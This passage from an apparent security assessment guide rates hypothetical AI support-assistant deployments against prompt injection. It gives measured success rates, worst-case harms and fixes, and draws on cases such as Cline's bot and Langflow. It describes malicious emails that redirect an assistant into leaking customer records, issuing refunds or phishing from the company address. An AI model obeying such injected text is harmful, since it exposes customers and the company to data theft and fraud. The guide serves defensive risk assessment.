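| **Measured success** | Not tested | 20 of 100 emails (95% interval 13% to 29%) | 9 refunds from 600 emails; the best email worked in 6 of 20 repeats (15% to 52%) |
| **Worst credible harm** | Wrongly paid refunds of a few hundred pounds each | The details of all 40,000 customers | As B, plus about £50,000 in refunds and phishing from the company's address |
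| **Confidence** | Low for how often, high that no records can leak | High for single records, medium for all 40,000 | High for refunds, medium for the total |

The statement should also give the CVSS scores (4.3, 9.3 and 10.0), although these hardly separate B from C.

Known attacks on similar products help with the confidence entries. SalesBleed and EchoLeak both support B's path, so the company's test is not the only evidence for it. The £50,000 figure for C is less certain. Reaching it would take 500 refunds of £100 each, or about 1,700 emails if 30% of them work. Staff would probably notice before then, but the company has no evidence of how soon. If the company adds an alert and tests it, the assessor can lower the figure.

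A search that finds no similar incidents should not lower any of these entries, because the company built the assistant itself and the assistant's first incident might appear only in the company's own records.

### Patching the flaw or removing authority

A patch is usually the right choice when the flaw is in ordinary code and a complete fix exists. Langflow 1.3.0 made the code-checking function require a login, and the invented company could make its refund tool reject any order it has already refunded. Neither change removes anything honest users need.

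Prompt injection has no complete fix, so for B and C the better first step is to reduce what a redirected model can do. Suppose every successful email to Deployment B could extract all 40,000 records. With a 20% success rate, each malicious email would expose 8,000 records on average. A more resistant model with a 5% success rate would lower the average to 2,000 records. Limiting each search to the sender's own record would lower it to 0.2 records, even with the old model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth, quoted by ReversingLabs, describes such a limit as turning "a breach into a log entry". These averages count a record again each time it leaks, but the difference between the two changes is too large for that to matter.

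Cline chose the same remedy, removing the bot and deciding that any future automation would only read data and have no access to system commands. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a method that ties each release to a specific, recorded build. Khan had recommended similar steps, including separate credentials for test versions and official releases.

Removing authority from an AI system also removes something useful. If C can no longer issue refunds, an employee has to. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues more broadly in ReversingLabs' article that agents need enough freedom to find and repair their own faults. Maccherone expects companies to respond to the call for containment by adding more approval steps, and would prefer fast detection and correction. This may work for an agent whose mistakes are reversible, but it is a poor argument for letting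 a support assistant email customers' details to strangers, because that disclosure can't be undone.

The company can often keep most of the benefit. Once the refund tool checks the order and the card, Deployment C could continue to issue refunds under £20 automatically. Larger refunds and emails to anyone except the sender could wait for an employee's approval, and the tools themselves would enforce these limits.

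Whichever fix the company chooses, it should run the original attack again afterwards. Cline relied on a management page to confirm that a token had been revoked when it should have tried the token, and it now tests that revoked credentials fail. Langflow's patch also left a gap. It added a login requirement, but TrendAI reports that attackers got past it where the administrator had enabled anonymous login, because the server gave a session to anyone who asked.

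### When to assess again

An impact statement applies to one version of one product. A change to any of five parts can make it wrong.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model behind the service | The success-rate tests, with the same emails and settings |
| Prompt | A manager adds an instruction to be generous with refunds | The refund tests and the regular scan |
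| Tool | The refund limit rises from £100 to £1,000 | The inventory, attack paths, score and worst credible harm |
| Data | The record search also covers staff files | The inventory, score and worst credible harm |
| Users | A courier's agent can now write to the assistant | The threat model and the red team's starting access |

Not every small change needs a full assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt might need only the regular scan, but if a tool is added, the assessment needs a new attack path even if the model and prompt stay the same. Whoever approves product changes should have this table, because the assessor may not hear about a new tool until it is in use.

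Changes outside the product can also be a reason to revise a rating. On 20 November 2025, GitHub began deleting old cache files as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB, instead of only once every 24 hours. This change made the attack on Cline's cache much easier, and Cline's developers added their bot a month later. A flaw can also become more urgent long after its discovery. VulnCheck added one Langflow flaw with a 2024 CVE number to its list of exploited flaws only in August 2026.

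No change inside the company would have revealed either of these, so the rating also needs a fixed review date. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve indirect injection once and leave it behind. A review every three months would be reasonable for Deployment C, and once a year might be enough for A. At each review, the assessor can check the advisories for the product's packages, read about new attacks on similar assistants, and resend the emails that worked last time.
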